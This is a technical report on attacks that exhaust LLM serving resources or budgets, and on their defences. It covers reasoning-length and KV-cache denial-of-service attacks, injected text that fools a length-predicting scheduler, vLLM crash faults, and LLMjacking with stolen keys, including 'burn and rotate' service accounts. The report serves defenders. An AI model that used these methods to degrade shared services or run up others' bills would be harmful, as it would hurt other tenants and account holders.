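Each attack run in the table cost about a dollar or less, at assumed prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At Claude Fable 5.1's prices, the same tokens would cost 20 to 33 times as much.

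### How far can the two papers be reconciled?

The average number of hostile requests in progress is their arrival rate multiplied by how long each one runs. Suppose ThinkTrap's ten requests a minute were sent to Wang and colleagues' L40S, which takes 35 milliseconds per token. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, each response would last about 2.4 minutes, so about 24 would run at once. Together they would hold around 49,000 tokens, a little over a quarter of the roughly 180,000 that fit in memory. Other tenants would notice little under vLLM's default limit of 256 concurrent requests, but a queue would form if the limit were 16.

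With ThinkTrap's cap of 32,768 tokens, a full-length response would last 19 minutes, but the cache would fill in about five. Decoding slows as the cache fills, which would change these times, but the cache would still fill before the first response ended. So if the prompts drew responses of that length, ten requests a minute could overwhelm Wang and colleagues' GPU as well, even with continuous batching.

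The two results are compatible in principle, because the engine in Wang and colleagues' first experiment had spare capacity and the server in ThinkTrap had run out. ThinkTrap's server also ran out at an unusually low load. At 35 to 70 milliseconds per token, 16 requests on the L40S together produce 230 to 460 tokens per second, at least five times the 43 tokens per second that noticeably slowed ThinkTrap's four older cards.

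ThinkTrap's test of defences supports this reading. Li and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend 910B processors, again with ten hostile prompts a minute. The service collapsed when the software handled requests in order of arrival. A detector for repetitive text only postponed the collapse by a few dozen prompts. The service kept running when a scheduler switched between requests every 1,024 tokens, but legitimate long responses became slower. Li and colleagues expect that several attackers acting together would still clog the queue.

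Still, neither team ran the other's attack on its own server, and the set-up behind the 1 percent figure is not clearly documented. That figure is best read as a result for one poorly protected server.

### When does a higher model cost become a system failure?

Gu and colleagues point out that an amplification factor describes one component, while an outage happens to a whole system. Suppose a response normally takes time T, one stage accounts for a share f of it, and the user or application will wait until a deadline D. If the stages run one after another, an attack that makes that stage A times slower causes a missed deadline only if

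A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

In the Fill and Squeeze figures, time to first token (TTFT) rises far more than total response time. A 500-token response from Qwen3-8B normally takes about 17.5 seconds, and TTFT makes up less than 1 percent of that. The plain-text attack raised TTFT about 75-fold, to 11 seconds. If the user will wait 30 seconds, that increase alone would not make the response late, because TTFT would have to rise about 84-fold. But the attack also raised time per output token from 35 to 194 milliseconds, which adds about 80 seconds. In total, the response takes about six times as long as normal. The same calculation for Gemma, whose TTFT rose 742-fold, also gives about six.

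Some users fare much worse than these averages. In the plain-text attack on Qwen, the slowest 1 percent of requests waited at least 400 seconds for the first token.

The formula leaves out queues, which can turn a modest extra load into a long delay. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a request spends in the system is its processing time divided by the fraction of capacity that is free. Raising the load from 50 to 95 percent of capacity therefore increases that time from 2 to 20 times the processing time. Gu and colleagues cite GateDrain, an attack that makes local devices pass more of their inputs to a shared cloud model. It raised demand on the cloud model 2.16-fold, but the 99th-percentile delay for benign requests rose 2.26- to 12.8-fold because the service was already near capacity. When Wang and colleagues replayed recorded traffic patterns, the attack they tested cost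 40 percent less at busy hours, when ordinary requests already filled part of the cache.

Existing token limits can prevent the slowdown or replace it with truncated answers. Wang and colleagues' attack had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which had a combined limit of 8,192 tokens for prompt and response and tended to end its responses early. Mean time to first token was 127 milliseconds under attack and 144 without it. Because these limits can also cut off legitimate answers, Gu and colleagues recommend counting truncated and refused requests as well as delays.

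An expensive request slows down the users who share resources with it. Gu and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how long benign users are delayed and how much useful work the service completes, rather than the attacker's own response time. Memory isn't the only shared resource. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a software fault in vLLM that let a client sending one request at a time starve eight others.

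The consequences also depend on what an application does when a response is late. An application that switches to a second provider after ten seconds may hide the attack from its users, while one that keeps retrying the overloaded service adds to the queue.

### Can a different scheduler prevent this?

Wang and colleagues tested adding more hardware as a general remedy. Splitting a model over several GPUs leaves more room for the cache, because the GPUs share a single copy of the weights. For Qwen3-8B, the cache on eight L40S cards would hold about 2.2 million tokens, 12 times as many as on one card. With eight GPUs, the attack no longer had a meaningful effect. This shows that a larger cache takes more to fill, but the team kept the attack at a fixed strength, so they didn't establish whether an attacker with a larger budget would also fail.

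They discuss several changes to the scheduler without testing them:

- Skip-ahead admission would let a small request pass a large one that doesn't fit, which removes most head-of-line blocking. An attacker could respond by filling the gaps with small requests, and large legitimate requests might wait indefinitely.
- Evicting the request that uses the most memory, instead of the newest, would more often hit the attacker. It would also hit customers with long documents, whose requests take the longest to recompute.
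- Fair queuing and per-customer memory quotas would limit how much of the cache one customer can take.

None of these measures fully protects time per output token (TPOT), because requests that are already running keep their memory and slow each decoding step. Splitting long prompts into chunks doesn't solve the problem either, since the chunks together end up taking as much memory as the unsplit prompt.

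Another approach is to run short requests first. *Clairvoyant* (2026) describes a scheduler that does this on servers that handle one request at a time, by predicting each response's length. But the prediction depends on text that the customer writes. In *Jumping the Line*, Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026) attacked TRAIL, a scheduler that predicts length from the model's internal state. By adding text to requests, they lowered the predicted length by as much as 83 percent, although open-ended answers still averaged several hundred tokens.

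With 16 places in the batch, the altered requests finished about 1.4 times as fast, and the worst-affected 5 percent of ordinary requests took at least 1.4 times as long as before. Rounding predictions up to multiples of 128 tokens reduced these factors to 1.25 and 1.13. However, Dai and colleagues needed access to the model and the predictor to write the added text, and they tested workloads of only 25 requests. Part of the speed-up came from shorter responses, and the answers often got worse. Even so, a scheduler that relies on predicted length gives customers a reason to manipulate the prediction.

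None of this has been tested on a large commercial service. The closest evidence comes from a production deployment of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, with eight H20 GPUs for each copy, which Wang and colleagues observed but did not attack. They used the pace of responses to estimate cache use, and chose the right range 77 percent of the time with one copy and 68 percent when a load balancer spread requests over two. On their own test server the figure was 87 percent. The cache was never more than 63 percent full in the two-copy test, so the test does not show how the service behaves when memory runs out. An attacker would also have to fill many copies at once to affect all tenants, and neither team has measured how much that would cost or how quickly a provider could add capacity.

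## Which software faults let a single request stop the server?

Some requests stop a server before the model produces any tokens, or crash the program that runs the model. Ordinary programming mistakes cause these failures, so adding GPUs doesn't prevent them. Extra GPUs and shorter responses do help against prompts that overload a server by making the model do a lot of computation.

vLLM divides the work between two processes. The API server checks and prepares each request, and the engine core schedules it and runs the model. The API server handles its connections on an event loop, a single thread that works on one request until it has to wait for something and then turns to another. That's efficient as long as each piece of work is short. If one piece takes a minute, every other customer waits a minute, even if the GPUs are idle.

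When the engine core crashes, every request on that engine fails. Running more copies of the engine limits how many customers one crash affects, but the attacker can send the crashing request again, and a gateway that retries failed requests may pass it to the next copy. Token limits don't help much, since the crashing request may need only one token of output, or none.

### Six faults in vLLM

Software projects announce security faults in advisories, and most faults receive a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue. The scores below use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores of 6.5 and 7.5 here both describe a complete loss of availability, and differ only in that the attacker needs an account for the faults scored 6.5.

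| Fault | Access needed | Effect | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked count (CVE-2026-34756) | An account, or none if the server requires no key | API server freezes, then runs out of memory | 6.5 | 0.19.0 |
| Oversized header (CVE-2025-48956) | None | API server runs out of memory | 7.5 | 0.10.1.1 |
| Customer-supplied chat template (CVE-2025-61620) | An account | Processor time or memory runs out | 6.5 | 0.11.0 |
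| Template options (CVE-2025-62426) | An account | API server freezes until the work is done | 6.5 | 0.11.1 |
| Speculative-decoding workload (CVE-2026-54234) | None, if the attacker can reach the gRPC interface | Engine crashes | 7.5 | 0.24.0 |
| Unsafe tensor loading (CVE-2025-62164) | An account | Crash, possibly control of the server | 8.8 | 0.11.1, but only in part |

One fault involves the field that sets how many alternative responses a customer wants to one prompt. vLLM checked that the number was at least one but set no maximum. OSV's *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes how the server copied the request once for each response in a single uninterrupted loop. During the loop, the server answered no other requests, not even health checks, and its memory use grew by gigabytes per second until the operating system killed it. This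 happened before the request reached the scheduler. The entry's title calls the attack unauthenticated, but the severity score of 6.5 in OSV's *CVE-2026-34756* (2026) assumes that the attacker has an account. Both can be right because vLLM requires no API key unless the operator sets one.

The fix limits the number of responses per request, but the default limit of 16,384 is high, at 64 times the 256 requests that vLLM puts into a step by default. A request at the limit no longer crashes the server, but it can still delay later requests for a long time. vLLM's operator guide, *Security*, suggests a limit of 64 or 128 for public services.

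The same mistake recurs in other request fields. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists a 2024 fault in an option that returns the best of several responses. In August 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3704* (2026) described another in the prompt field, which accepts a list. Each item became a separate request to the engine, and nothing limited the length of the list until version 0.26.0.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2021* (2026) reports that a single enormous header could exhaust the server's memory. Headers are the metadata sent before the body of a web request, and they include the API key. The server has to read them before it can check the key, so an attacker didn't need one. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48956* rates the fault "Important" for that reason and recommends a proxy with strict header limits for anyone who can't upgrade yet.

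A chat template turns a list of messages into the single text that the model receives. vLLM let customers supply their own templates in Jinja, a template language that includes loops. A template with enough nested loops can occupy a processor or fill memory before the model receives any text. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013*, forbidding the template field did not prevent this, because customers could also send a template through a second field meant for extra settings.

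That second field also caused the fault in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026). A customer could use it to make the server split text into tokens while the event loop waited, so a long text froze the server for everyone. The original advisory dates from November 2025, according to OSV's *GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p* (2025). OSV describes the attacker as an authenticated user, but vLLM currently lists one of the two affected endpoints as not protected by the API key.

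The speculative-decoding fault is in the engine itself. When the main model rejects a guessed token, it draws a replacement. Tokens are numbered from zero to one less than the vocabulary size. *CVE-2026-54234*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a pattern of valid requests that made the engine draw a number one too high. The engine converted this number to minus one and passed it back to the component that guesses tokens. No token has that number, so the GPU process crashed and every other customer's request failed too.

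This attack takes several requests, which can arrive over gRPC, an optional interface for programs inside the same data centre. vLLM's gRPC interface has no authentication, so Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* lists no required privileges and advises operators to restrict access to the interface. A different speculative-decoding mode had a fault that a single request could trigger by accident. *CVE-2026-44223* (2026) records that, until version 0.20.0, any request with a penalty for repetition, an ordinary setting, crashed the engine.

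Unsafe tensor loading is the most serious of the six. Customers can send a prompt as embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, in an array called a tensor. A sparse tensor saves space by listing only the non-zero numbers and their positions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* reports that vLLM unpacked sparse tensors without checking that the positions lay inside the array. A position outside the array made the server write elsewhere in its memory, which could crash it or possibly let the attacker run code. The severity score of 8.8 in OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) assumes the attacker has an account, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the attack as unauthenticated.

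Fixing this took several attempts. Version 0.11.1 only switched the feature off by default, which OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) called "not sufficient". Servers that needed the feature remained vulnerable until 0.13.0, the first version outside the affected range in NVD's *CVE-2026-56340*. A later form of the check relied on a switch shared by the whole process. If one request contained two tensors, the code handling one could turn the check off while the other was loading. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) lists 0.26.0 as the version that fixed this flaw, almost nine months after the original advisory.

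### Repairs that cover more than one fault

Limits on every field are the easiest protection, but the server has to check them before it does the work they are meant to prevent. GitLab lists a case in which vLLM checked its 25 MB limit on audio uploads only after reading the whole file into memory. Limits also have to cover the size of data after unpacking. A sparse tensor of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes, so vLLM now caps the expanded size at 2 GiB by default. Finally, a limit has to apply on every route to the same code. vLLM's ten-minute limit on decoded audio at first covered the transcription endpoint but not audio sent in a chat.

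Slow work should run outside the event loop, in other threads or processes, so that the server can keep answering requests. Each job also needs a timeout, because enough slow jobs will occupy all the workers. For example, customers can require the output to match a text pattern, and some short patterns take so long to prepare that the job effectively never finishes. vLLM added a time limit for two of the libraries that prepare these patterns, but the fix missed a third, for which GitLab lists a separate advisory.

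Separate processes keep a crash in one from bringing down the other, but all requests share the engine core. GitLab describes three places where an error that should have caused only one request to be rejected shut down the engine for everyone. Separation can also hide a failure. In a fault recorded in vuln.today's *Vllm*, a malformed request stopped the part of the engine that receives new work, but the API server's health check kept reporting success. Later requests hung until someone restarted the server. A health check that requests one token from the model would have detected the failure.

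A gateway in front of the server can block endpoints and options that customers don't need. vLLM's guide calls this the most effective approach. The engine's built-in key isn't enough because it protects only some endpoints, and the documentation confirms that anyone who can reach the others can run the model or pause the server without a key. A gateway can't block options that customers rely on, such as a repetition penalty, so the only remedies for that crash were to upgrade or to switch off the affected speculative-decoding mode.

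### How long do operators have to patch?

CVE-2026-33626, a fault in another open-source engine, LMDeploy, gives some idea of the time available, although it is not a denial-of-service fault. LMDeploy fetched images from any web address a customer supplied, including private addresses that only the server could reach, so an attacker could use it to explore the network behind the server.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports an attack on one of the security company's decoy servers 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, looking for cloud credentials and databases, and also tried a command that disconnects engines from one another. Nobody had published a working exploit, but the advisory named the file, the field and the missing check, which Sysdig considers enough to write one, especially with a language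 model's help.

The interval could instead be measured from 18 April 2026, when LMDeploy's own repository published the advisory, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig excludes this period because repository notices are hard to search. It also set up the vulnerable decoy only after the later notice, so it couldn't have seen any attempt before then. One attack on one decoy doesn't establish a typical interval, but it shows that a monthly patching schedule can be far too slow, even for an engine much less popular than vLLM.

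Attackers can start working on exploits for many vLLM faults before an advisory is published. Under vLLM's *Security Policy*, the project rates most denial-of-service faults as moderate and fixes them in public, while it prepares fixes for critical and high-severity faults in private. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54234*, the speculative-decoding fix was merged on 10 June 2026. Version 0.24.0, which contained the fix, came out on 29 June, and the CVE entry followed on 6 July. Anyone who read the code changes had 19 days to work out the fault before operators could install a release that fixed it.

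Some organisations learn about vLLM vulnerabilities before the public does. Sidhpurwala (2025) announced this advance-notice scheme in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, when it was open only to distributors of open-source operating systems. The current policy also admits organisations that run vLLM on a large scale, and typically gives a few days' notice.

Operators who wait for a CVE number before upgrading can leave a server exposed for months. vuln.today dates three crashes in vLLM's gRPC interface to 25 October, almost four months after version 0.24.0 had fixed them. By then vLLM had reached version 0.32.0. A new version came out about every two weeks, so an operator who upgrades once a quarter is usually several versions behind. But an upgrade can change what the model writes, and testing for that takes time. A gateway rule, or switching off the affected feature, can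 protect the server for the first day.

### What does a count of advisories show?

In late October 2026, vuln.today listed 113 CVEs for vLLM. Another tracker's page, *vllm-project vllm Vulnerabilities*, had listed 37 in June. The two trackers may count differently, and part of the rise reflects how and when entries were recorded. Ten of vuln.today's entries have timestamps in the same minute on 25 October, although vLLM fixed the faults they describe over several releases. Three entries from September and October describe variants of one missing check on the tokens that end a response.

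Severity scores are also hard to compare over time because many recent entries use version 4.0 of the scoring system. In that version, a crash that requires an account to trigger scores 7.1 ("high") instead of 6.5 ("medium"), although the danger is the same.

The count is a poor measure of how exposed a particular server is. Many of the October faults affect only models that accept images, audio or video, or a configuration that the operator has to choose. The total also includes faults that don't stop the server, such as CVE-2025-46570, which concerns the timing of the shared cache. The individual entries are more useful, because they show which versions and settings to avoid and which mistakes the developers repeat. The vLLM developers repeatedly apply limits to one route but not another, and write new code without the checks in the old code. For instance, the gRPC crashes arose in a new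 Rust component that omitted checks already present in the Python version.

None of the 37 CVEs in the June list was in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, though nine had a public exploit. Absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of safety, since the LMDeploy fault wasn't listed when Sysdig reported the attack. For the count fault, MITRE's *CVE-2026-34756* includes a CISA note that records no exploitation, but CISA wrote the note four days after the advisory.

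Popular software attracts more people looking for faults, so a shorter list of known faults doesn't show that another engine is safer. In November 2026, OffSeq's *Threat Radar*, an online vulnerability tracker, described a fault that let attackers without an account exhaust memory in LMDeploy, much as the header fault did in vLLM. An engine's fault count also leaves out faults in its add-ons. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported in October that LMCache, which stores KV caches for vLLM, had a critical fault with no fix. The fault affected servers that ran LMCache as a separate process on an address other machines could reach, and upgrading vLLM would not have removed it.

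## Which limits keep load and spending bounded?

LLMjacking means using someone else's paid access to a language model. It can ruin a customer financially even when the API works correctly, because the provider bills the account for every request that carries a valid key. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) describes such cases from the work of Mandiant, the company's incident-response firm.

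In some incidents, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone revoked the attackers' access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). One intruder made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026). In several incidents, the intruder switched on the cloud provider's language models, which the victim had never used.

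Many of the thieves resell the access. One service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and passed almost $1 million in costs to a single company. Covering those costs would take more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at that price. Google calls these resale gateways "LLM Mixers". TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* explains that they pool stolen credentials, meter each subscriber's use and hide where the requests come from. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some groups now specialise in breaking in and others in selling the access.

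Mandiant gets called to serious incidents, so these figures show how large a loss can become but not how often such losses happen. The Hacker News quotes Google as saying that large bills build up in "a matter of hours". TechRadar writes of six-figure bills within minutes, but the passages it quotes from Google don't support that.

Security specialists call an attack on a customer's budget a denial of wallet, by analogy with denial of service. The thieves in Google's report wanted cheap access to models and ran up the bill as a side effect, but someone who wants to hurt a competitor could do so on purpose. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that lists common software risks, covers both motives. It applies the term to any application that lets users run a model excessively and without control. The consequences it lists include outages, economic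 loss and the copying of a model through its answers.

### How much can a stolen key cost?

The greatest possible loss is roughly

exposure = minutes until someone stops it × (input tokens per minute × input price + output tokens per minute × output price)

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table combines these prices with Anthropic's limits for this model in its three standard tiers.

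| Tier | Input and output tokens per minute | Cost per minute at full use | Monthly spending cap | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500,000 and 100,000 | $8 | $500 | About 1 hour |
| Build | 1,500,000 and 300,000 | $24 | $1,000 | About 42 minutes |
| Scale | 4,000,000 and 800,000 | $64 | $200,000 | About 52 hours |

A thief who used a Scale account at full speed would spend about $31,000 in eight hours and $92,000 in a day. The one-day total is close to the daily losses in Google's report, so those losses don't require an unusually large account.

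The true maximum is higher, because other models have separate allowances. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and shares its limit with Fable 5 but not with Fable 5.2. A thief who used both allowances on a Scale account could spend $144 a minute and reach the monthly cap in 23 hours. Input that the service reads from its prefix cache costs $0.20 per million tokens but doesn't count towards the token limit. Rereading 10,000 cached tokens in each of 13,000 requests a minute would add $26 a minute.

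Anthropic's ramp limits let an organisation's use of a model rise each minute to at most one step above its recent peak, with the step size varying by model. A thief who takes over a quiet account therefore can't use it at full speed immediately.

### Why no single limit is enough

Each kind of limit bounds one quantity and leaves others open.

| Limit on | What it bounds | What it leaves open | Cost to honest users with long tasks |
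|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Number of new requests | Size of each request | Little for a single long request, but agents that make many short calls have to wait |
| Tokens per minute | Speed of work and spending | Memory held, and total spending over days | One long document can use up a minute's allowance |
| Concurrent requests | Places taken in the batch | Size of each request | A few long jobs fill the allowance for minutes |
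| KV-cache memory | Crowding-out of other customers | Spending | Very long conversations wait, or can't run |
| Output and reasoning length | Cost of one response | Number of responses | The answer may stop midway or never begin |
| Elapsed time | How long a request keeps its place | Work done before the deadline | Tasks that normally finish can fail on a busy server |
| Money | Total loss | Speed of the loss, and delays for other customers | All work stops |

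A limit on requests is the easiest kind to enforce, but also the easiest to get around. The 500,000 calls in Google's report averaged just over 1,000 a minute, below the 4,000 requests a minute that even the Start tier allows for Fable 5.2. The number of requests is also a poor guide to their cost. At Fable 5.2's prices, the output of 1,000 requests costs $8 if each response has 200 tokens and $800 if each has 20,000.

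Request limits also waste capacity. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* that such a limit turns away customers who have reached it even when the server is otherwise idle.

Anthropic enforces its limits with a method called a token bucket. The "tokens" in this name are credits, which can stand for requests, units of text or money. The credits refill at a steady rate until the bucket is full. Suppose a Start customer's bucket holds credits for 100,000 output tokens and refills at about 1,667 a second. After a quiet spell the customer can use all 100,000 at once. From then on, a 5,000-token response takes three seconds to earn. Over t seconds, the customer can use at most

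100,000 + 1,667 × t

tokens, which is 200,000 in the first minute and about 100,000 in each minute after that. A simpler counter that resets every minute would allow 200,000 tokens within a second or two, half just before the reset and half just after it. Anthropic may also enforce a limit over shorter intervals, so that 60 requests a minute becomes one a second.

Token limits don't reflect how long a request occupies memory. At 35 milliseconds per token, Qwen3-8B on the L40S takes 560 seconds to write 16,000 tokens, whether in 16 consecutive responses of 1,000 tokens or one long response. Excluding prompts, the KV cache holds an average of 500 tokens during the short responses and 8,000 during the long one, so the long response uses 16 times as much memory for the same output charge.

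A memory quota for each customer addresses this directly, but a strict one can reject legitimate requests even when memory is free. If every customer could hold at most 20,000 of that server's 180,000 tokens, a 30,000-token document could never run, even on an idle server. Applying the quota only when other customers are waiting avoids most of this waste, but if they arrive while the document is running, the engine must either let it finish or evict it.

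Time limits restrict honest users most during an attack. With a 60-second limit, Qwen3-8B could normally generate about 1,700 tokens. Under the plain-text Fill and Squeeze attack, which delays the first token and slows decoding, it could generate only about 250.

### Limiting the work or only the result

Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the work that enters a compute-intensive stage, from emission caps, which limit only the results that leave it. For example, software that finds objects in images proposes many overlapping boxes, then compares them to remove duplicates. If it compares every pair, 10,000 boxes need about 50 million comparisons. Admitting only the best 1,000 boxes cuts this to about 500,000. Capping the output at 100 objects saves no comparisons, because the software has already made them by the time the cap applies.

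A maximum output length bounds a language model's work if the engine enforces it during decoding, since each new token becomes input to the next pass. Shortening a finished response before displaying it saves nothing. A limit on the visible answer doesn't bound the cost if hidden reasoning doesn't count towards it. The customer may pay for 20,000 tokens when the user sees only 300. An application that reads web pages has to cap the amount of retrieved text before it reaches the model.

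Agents need a budget for the whole task as well as for each response, because spending can add up even when every response stays within its own limit. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, writes 5,000 tokens at each and sends the whole conversation back to the model every time. It writes 100,000 tokens in total, which cost $4 at Fable 5.2's prices. It also resends 950,000 tokens of its own earlier output, which cost $7.60 at the full input price, or about 19 cents if the service reads them all from its cache.

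Gu and colleagues think such work budgets could defend many kinds of model, but warn that the caps reduce usefulness and can be unfair. A model that reaches its limit while still reasoning may return no answer, yet the customer still pays for the reasoning. Raising the limit for particular customers or tasks helps, as long as the limit is set by the application, not by the text of the request, which an attacker may have written.

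### Fair queuing by tokens served

A fixed limit applies whether or not the server is busy. Fair queuing lets customers use spare capacity freely and divides the server's capacity among them when it runs short. Network equipment has long shared its links this way. However, the classic methods need to know the size of each item in advance, and the length of a response isn't known until it ends.

The Virtual Token Counter, the scheduler that Sheng and colleagues designed, solves this by charging customers for tokens as the server processes them:

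1. Each customer has a counter, which starts at zero.
2. When a customer with nothing in the queue sends a request, the scheduler raises that customer's counter to the lowest counter among those already waiting, unless it's higher already. If the queue is empty, the scheduler uses the counter of the customer who last left it.
3. When memory becomes free, the scheduler picks the customer with the lowest counter, admits that customer's oldest request and immediately adds the cost of the prompt to the counter. It repeats this until the next request doesn't fit.
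4. After every decoding step, the scheduler adds the cost of the new tokens to the counters of the customers who received them.

Suppose an input token counts as 1 unit and an output token as 5, the same ratio as in Fable 5.2's prices. Anna and Ben have requests waiting, and their counters are at 60,000 and 55,000. Carla returns after a quiet week with a counter of 10,000. The second step raises her counter to 55,000, the same as Ben's. Without that increase, her quiet week would let her use 45,000 units of service before Ben's next turn. If the scheduler then admits Carla's 2,000-token prompt, her counter rises to 57,000 and Ben is next.

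Sheng and colleagues prove that if two customers both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive during it differs by at most

2 × max(input weight × longest prompt, output weight × tokens that fit in memory)

however long the period lasts and however many requests either customer sends. With the same weights and room for 180,000 tokens, as for Qwen3-8B on the L40S, the maximum difference is 360,000 output tokens. That is a loose guarantee over a few minutes and a good one over a day. The team also proves that no scheduler can do much better if it never leaves usable memory idle and never interrupts a running request. For any such scheduler, some pattern of requests produces a gap at least half as large.

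Sheng and colleagues added the scheduler to an existing serving system in about 100 lines of code. They compared it with three alternatives: serving requests in order of arrival, limiting requests per minute, and a version of the scheduler without the second step. They report that each alternative failed in at least one workload.

Honest customers with long tasks fare reasonably well under this scheme because the scheduler doesn't interrupt a long response. The response does raise the customer's counter, so their next request may wait. Providers can also give customers who pay more a larger share by raising their counters more slowly.

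Sheng and colleagues also derive a maximum wait for a customer who has nothing queued or running. This maximum doesn't depend on how many requests others send, but it grows with the number of other customers. The method depends on knowing who the customers are, because an attacker with 100 accounts counts as 100 customers and gets 100 shares. A provider should therefore keep one counter for each billing account rather than each key, and make new accounts harder to open or limit what they can do. Anthropic may start new organisations below its standard limits for this reason.

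*Equinox* (2025) questions whether tokens are the right unit. It argues that customers with equal token totals can have very different experiences, depending on whether their tokens come in many short requests or a few long ones. It proposes two counters instead, one for what the user experiences and one for how well the GPU is used. Both rely on predictions of latency, output length and hardware load, so they lose an advantage of the Virtual Token Counter, which works without predictions.

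### Can the provider spot a costly request in advance?

Predicting response length improves fair queuing on average, but not its worst-case guarantee. The second version of Sheng and colleagues' scheduler adds the predicted length to the customer's counter when it admits a request, then corrects the counter as the tokens arrive. The simplest predictor they tested averages the lengths of the customer's last five responses. A customer could lower the prediction for a long request by sending five short ones first, but would gain little, because the counter catches up during the long response. A scheduler that runs short requests first has no such correction, so a false prediction does more damage there.

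Refusing requests because they look expensive is much riskier. The length predictor that Liu and colleagues built for ReasoningBomb explained less than a third of the variation in length on a model it wasn't trained on. A provider that used such a predictor to refuse long requests would also refuse many ordinary ones. Even a perfect length predictor couldn't distinguish a puzzle written as an attack from a mathematician's genuine question.

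Detectors that monitor a response as the model generates it have a similar problem. The repetition detector that Li and colleagues tested against ThinkTrap adds some computation for every token, and the hostile prompts often avoid obvious repetition. The team warns that an aggressive setting might cut off genuine long answers, but its conference slides don't report a false-alarm rate.

A detector's false-positive rate largely determines whether it is usable. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are hostile, and a detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 90 hostile requests and 999 legitimate ones, so about eleven of every twelve alarms are false. Moving flagged requests to a slower queue does less harm than blocking them, because long legitimate tasks can still finish.

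Stolen access leaves clearer traces, because the thief often has to do something that the customer rarely does. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* notes that intruders sometimes request a higher quota for the models on Bedrock, Amazon's model-serving platform, and that the account's logs record the request. Calls to the models are also logged, but as read-only events, so anyone who filters the log for changes won't see them. Amazon also sells a service that looks for unusual use of models, though the page gives no error rates for it.

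Google advises customers to treat any unauthorised activation of a language-model service as a critical incident. If a company doesn't use such services, an alert for this should rarely be a false alarm. Theft is harder to detect at a company that already spends heavily on models, since a thief's requests may look like an ordinary rise in usage.

### Keys, caps and alerts

Restricting an API key limits what a thief can do with it. According to Sugue, Google advises restricting each key by model and usage. On the Scale tier, limiting a key to Fable 5.2 would reduce the exposure from $144 a minute to $64, and a tighter rate limit would reduce it further. AWS customers can write policies that block an account from using a particular model.

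These restrictions fail if the stolen credential can change them. In most of Google's cases, the intruders first obtained cloud credentials, which can grant much broader access than a model key. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 tried to create more API keys and enable further services in its victims' projects, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another attacker got around rate limits with a method called "burn and rotate", in which it kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts. It also watched the victim's billing page to see how much the attack had cost. Limits on individual service accounts don't stop this, so a limit has to cover the whole project or billing account. An application's everyday credentials shouldn't be able to create accounts, issue keys or raise quotas.

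Stronger login checks help against stolen passwords but not against stolen access tokens. The Hacker News describes a page run by UNC6993 that persuaded users to copy an active access token from the real service and paste it into the page. Anyone who has such a token doesn't need the password or the second login factor.

Customers also have to choose between a spending alert and a cut-off. An alert keeps the product running, but the loss grows until someone reacts. On a Scale account at $64 a minute, a half-hour delay costs $1,920, and a delay from midnight to eight in the morning costs about $31,000. A cut-off stops the spending automatically but also takes the product offline, and a thief with a Start customer's key could trigger that outage in about an hour.

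Splitting the account reduces this conflict. Anthropic lets customers divide their organisation into workspaces, each with its own spending and rate limits. If a thief steals the key to an experimental workspace capped at $2,000, the customer-facing product in another workspace keeps running. But the experimental workspace needs a rate limit too. Without one, the thief could use up the whole organisation's tokens per minute until the $2,000 ran out, and the product's requests would fail meanwhile. A limit on the default workspace may also not cover some usage, such as requests from Anthropic's web console, although the organisation's overall limit covers everything.

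When an organisation reaches its tier's monthly spending cap, Anthropic returns the same error code as for an ordinary rate limit, 429, but without the header that specifies when to retry. Software that retries every 429 error will keep failing, so applications have to distinguish the two cases. Anthropic sets no monthly cap for customers with individually negotiated terms, so they have to rely on one they set themselves.

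AWS describes a middle option, in which an alarm automatically triggers an action. For example, the first threshold could notify staff, the second could turn off expensive features, and only the third could stop everything. Each threshold should leave room for legitimate peaks in use, such as a monthly batch of long reports.

### Abandoned requests

Some of the load comes from responses that nobody will read. An 8,000-token response takes 280 seconds at 35 milliseconds per token. If the user closes the page after 30 seconds and the engine doesn't detect the disconnection, it keeps decoding and holding memory for more than four minutes. If an application times out after 30 seconds and retries three times, such an engine ends up running four copies of the same request at once.

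The server should stop decoding and free the request's memory as soon as the client disconnects. Every gateway between the client and the engine has to pass the disconnection on, or the engine's connection stays open and it keeps working. The provider should still count cancelled work toward the customer's limits. Otherwise, an attacker could repeatedly send long prompts and disconnect after the prefill without using up those limits.

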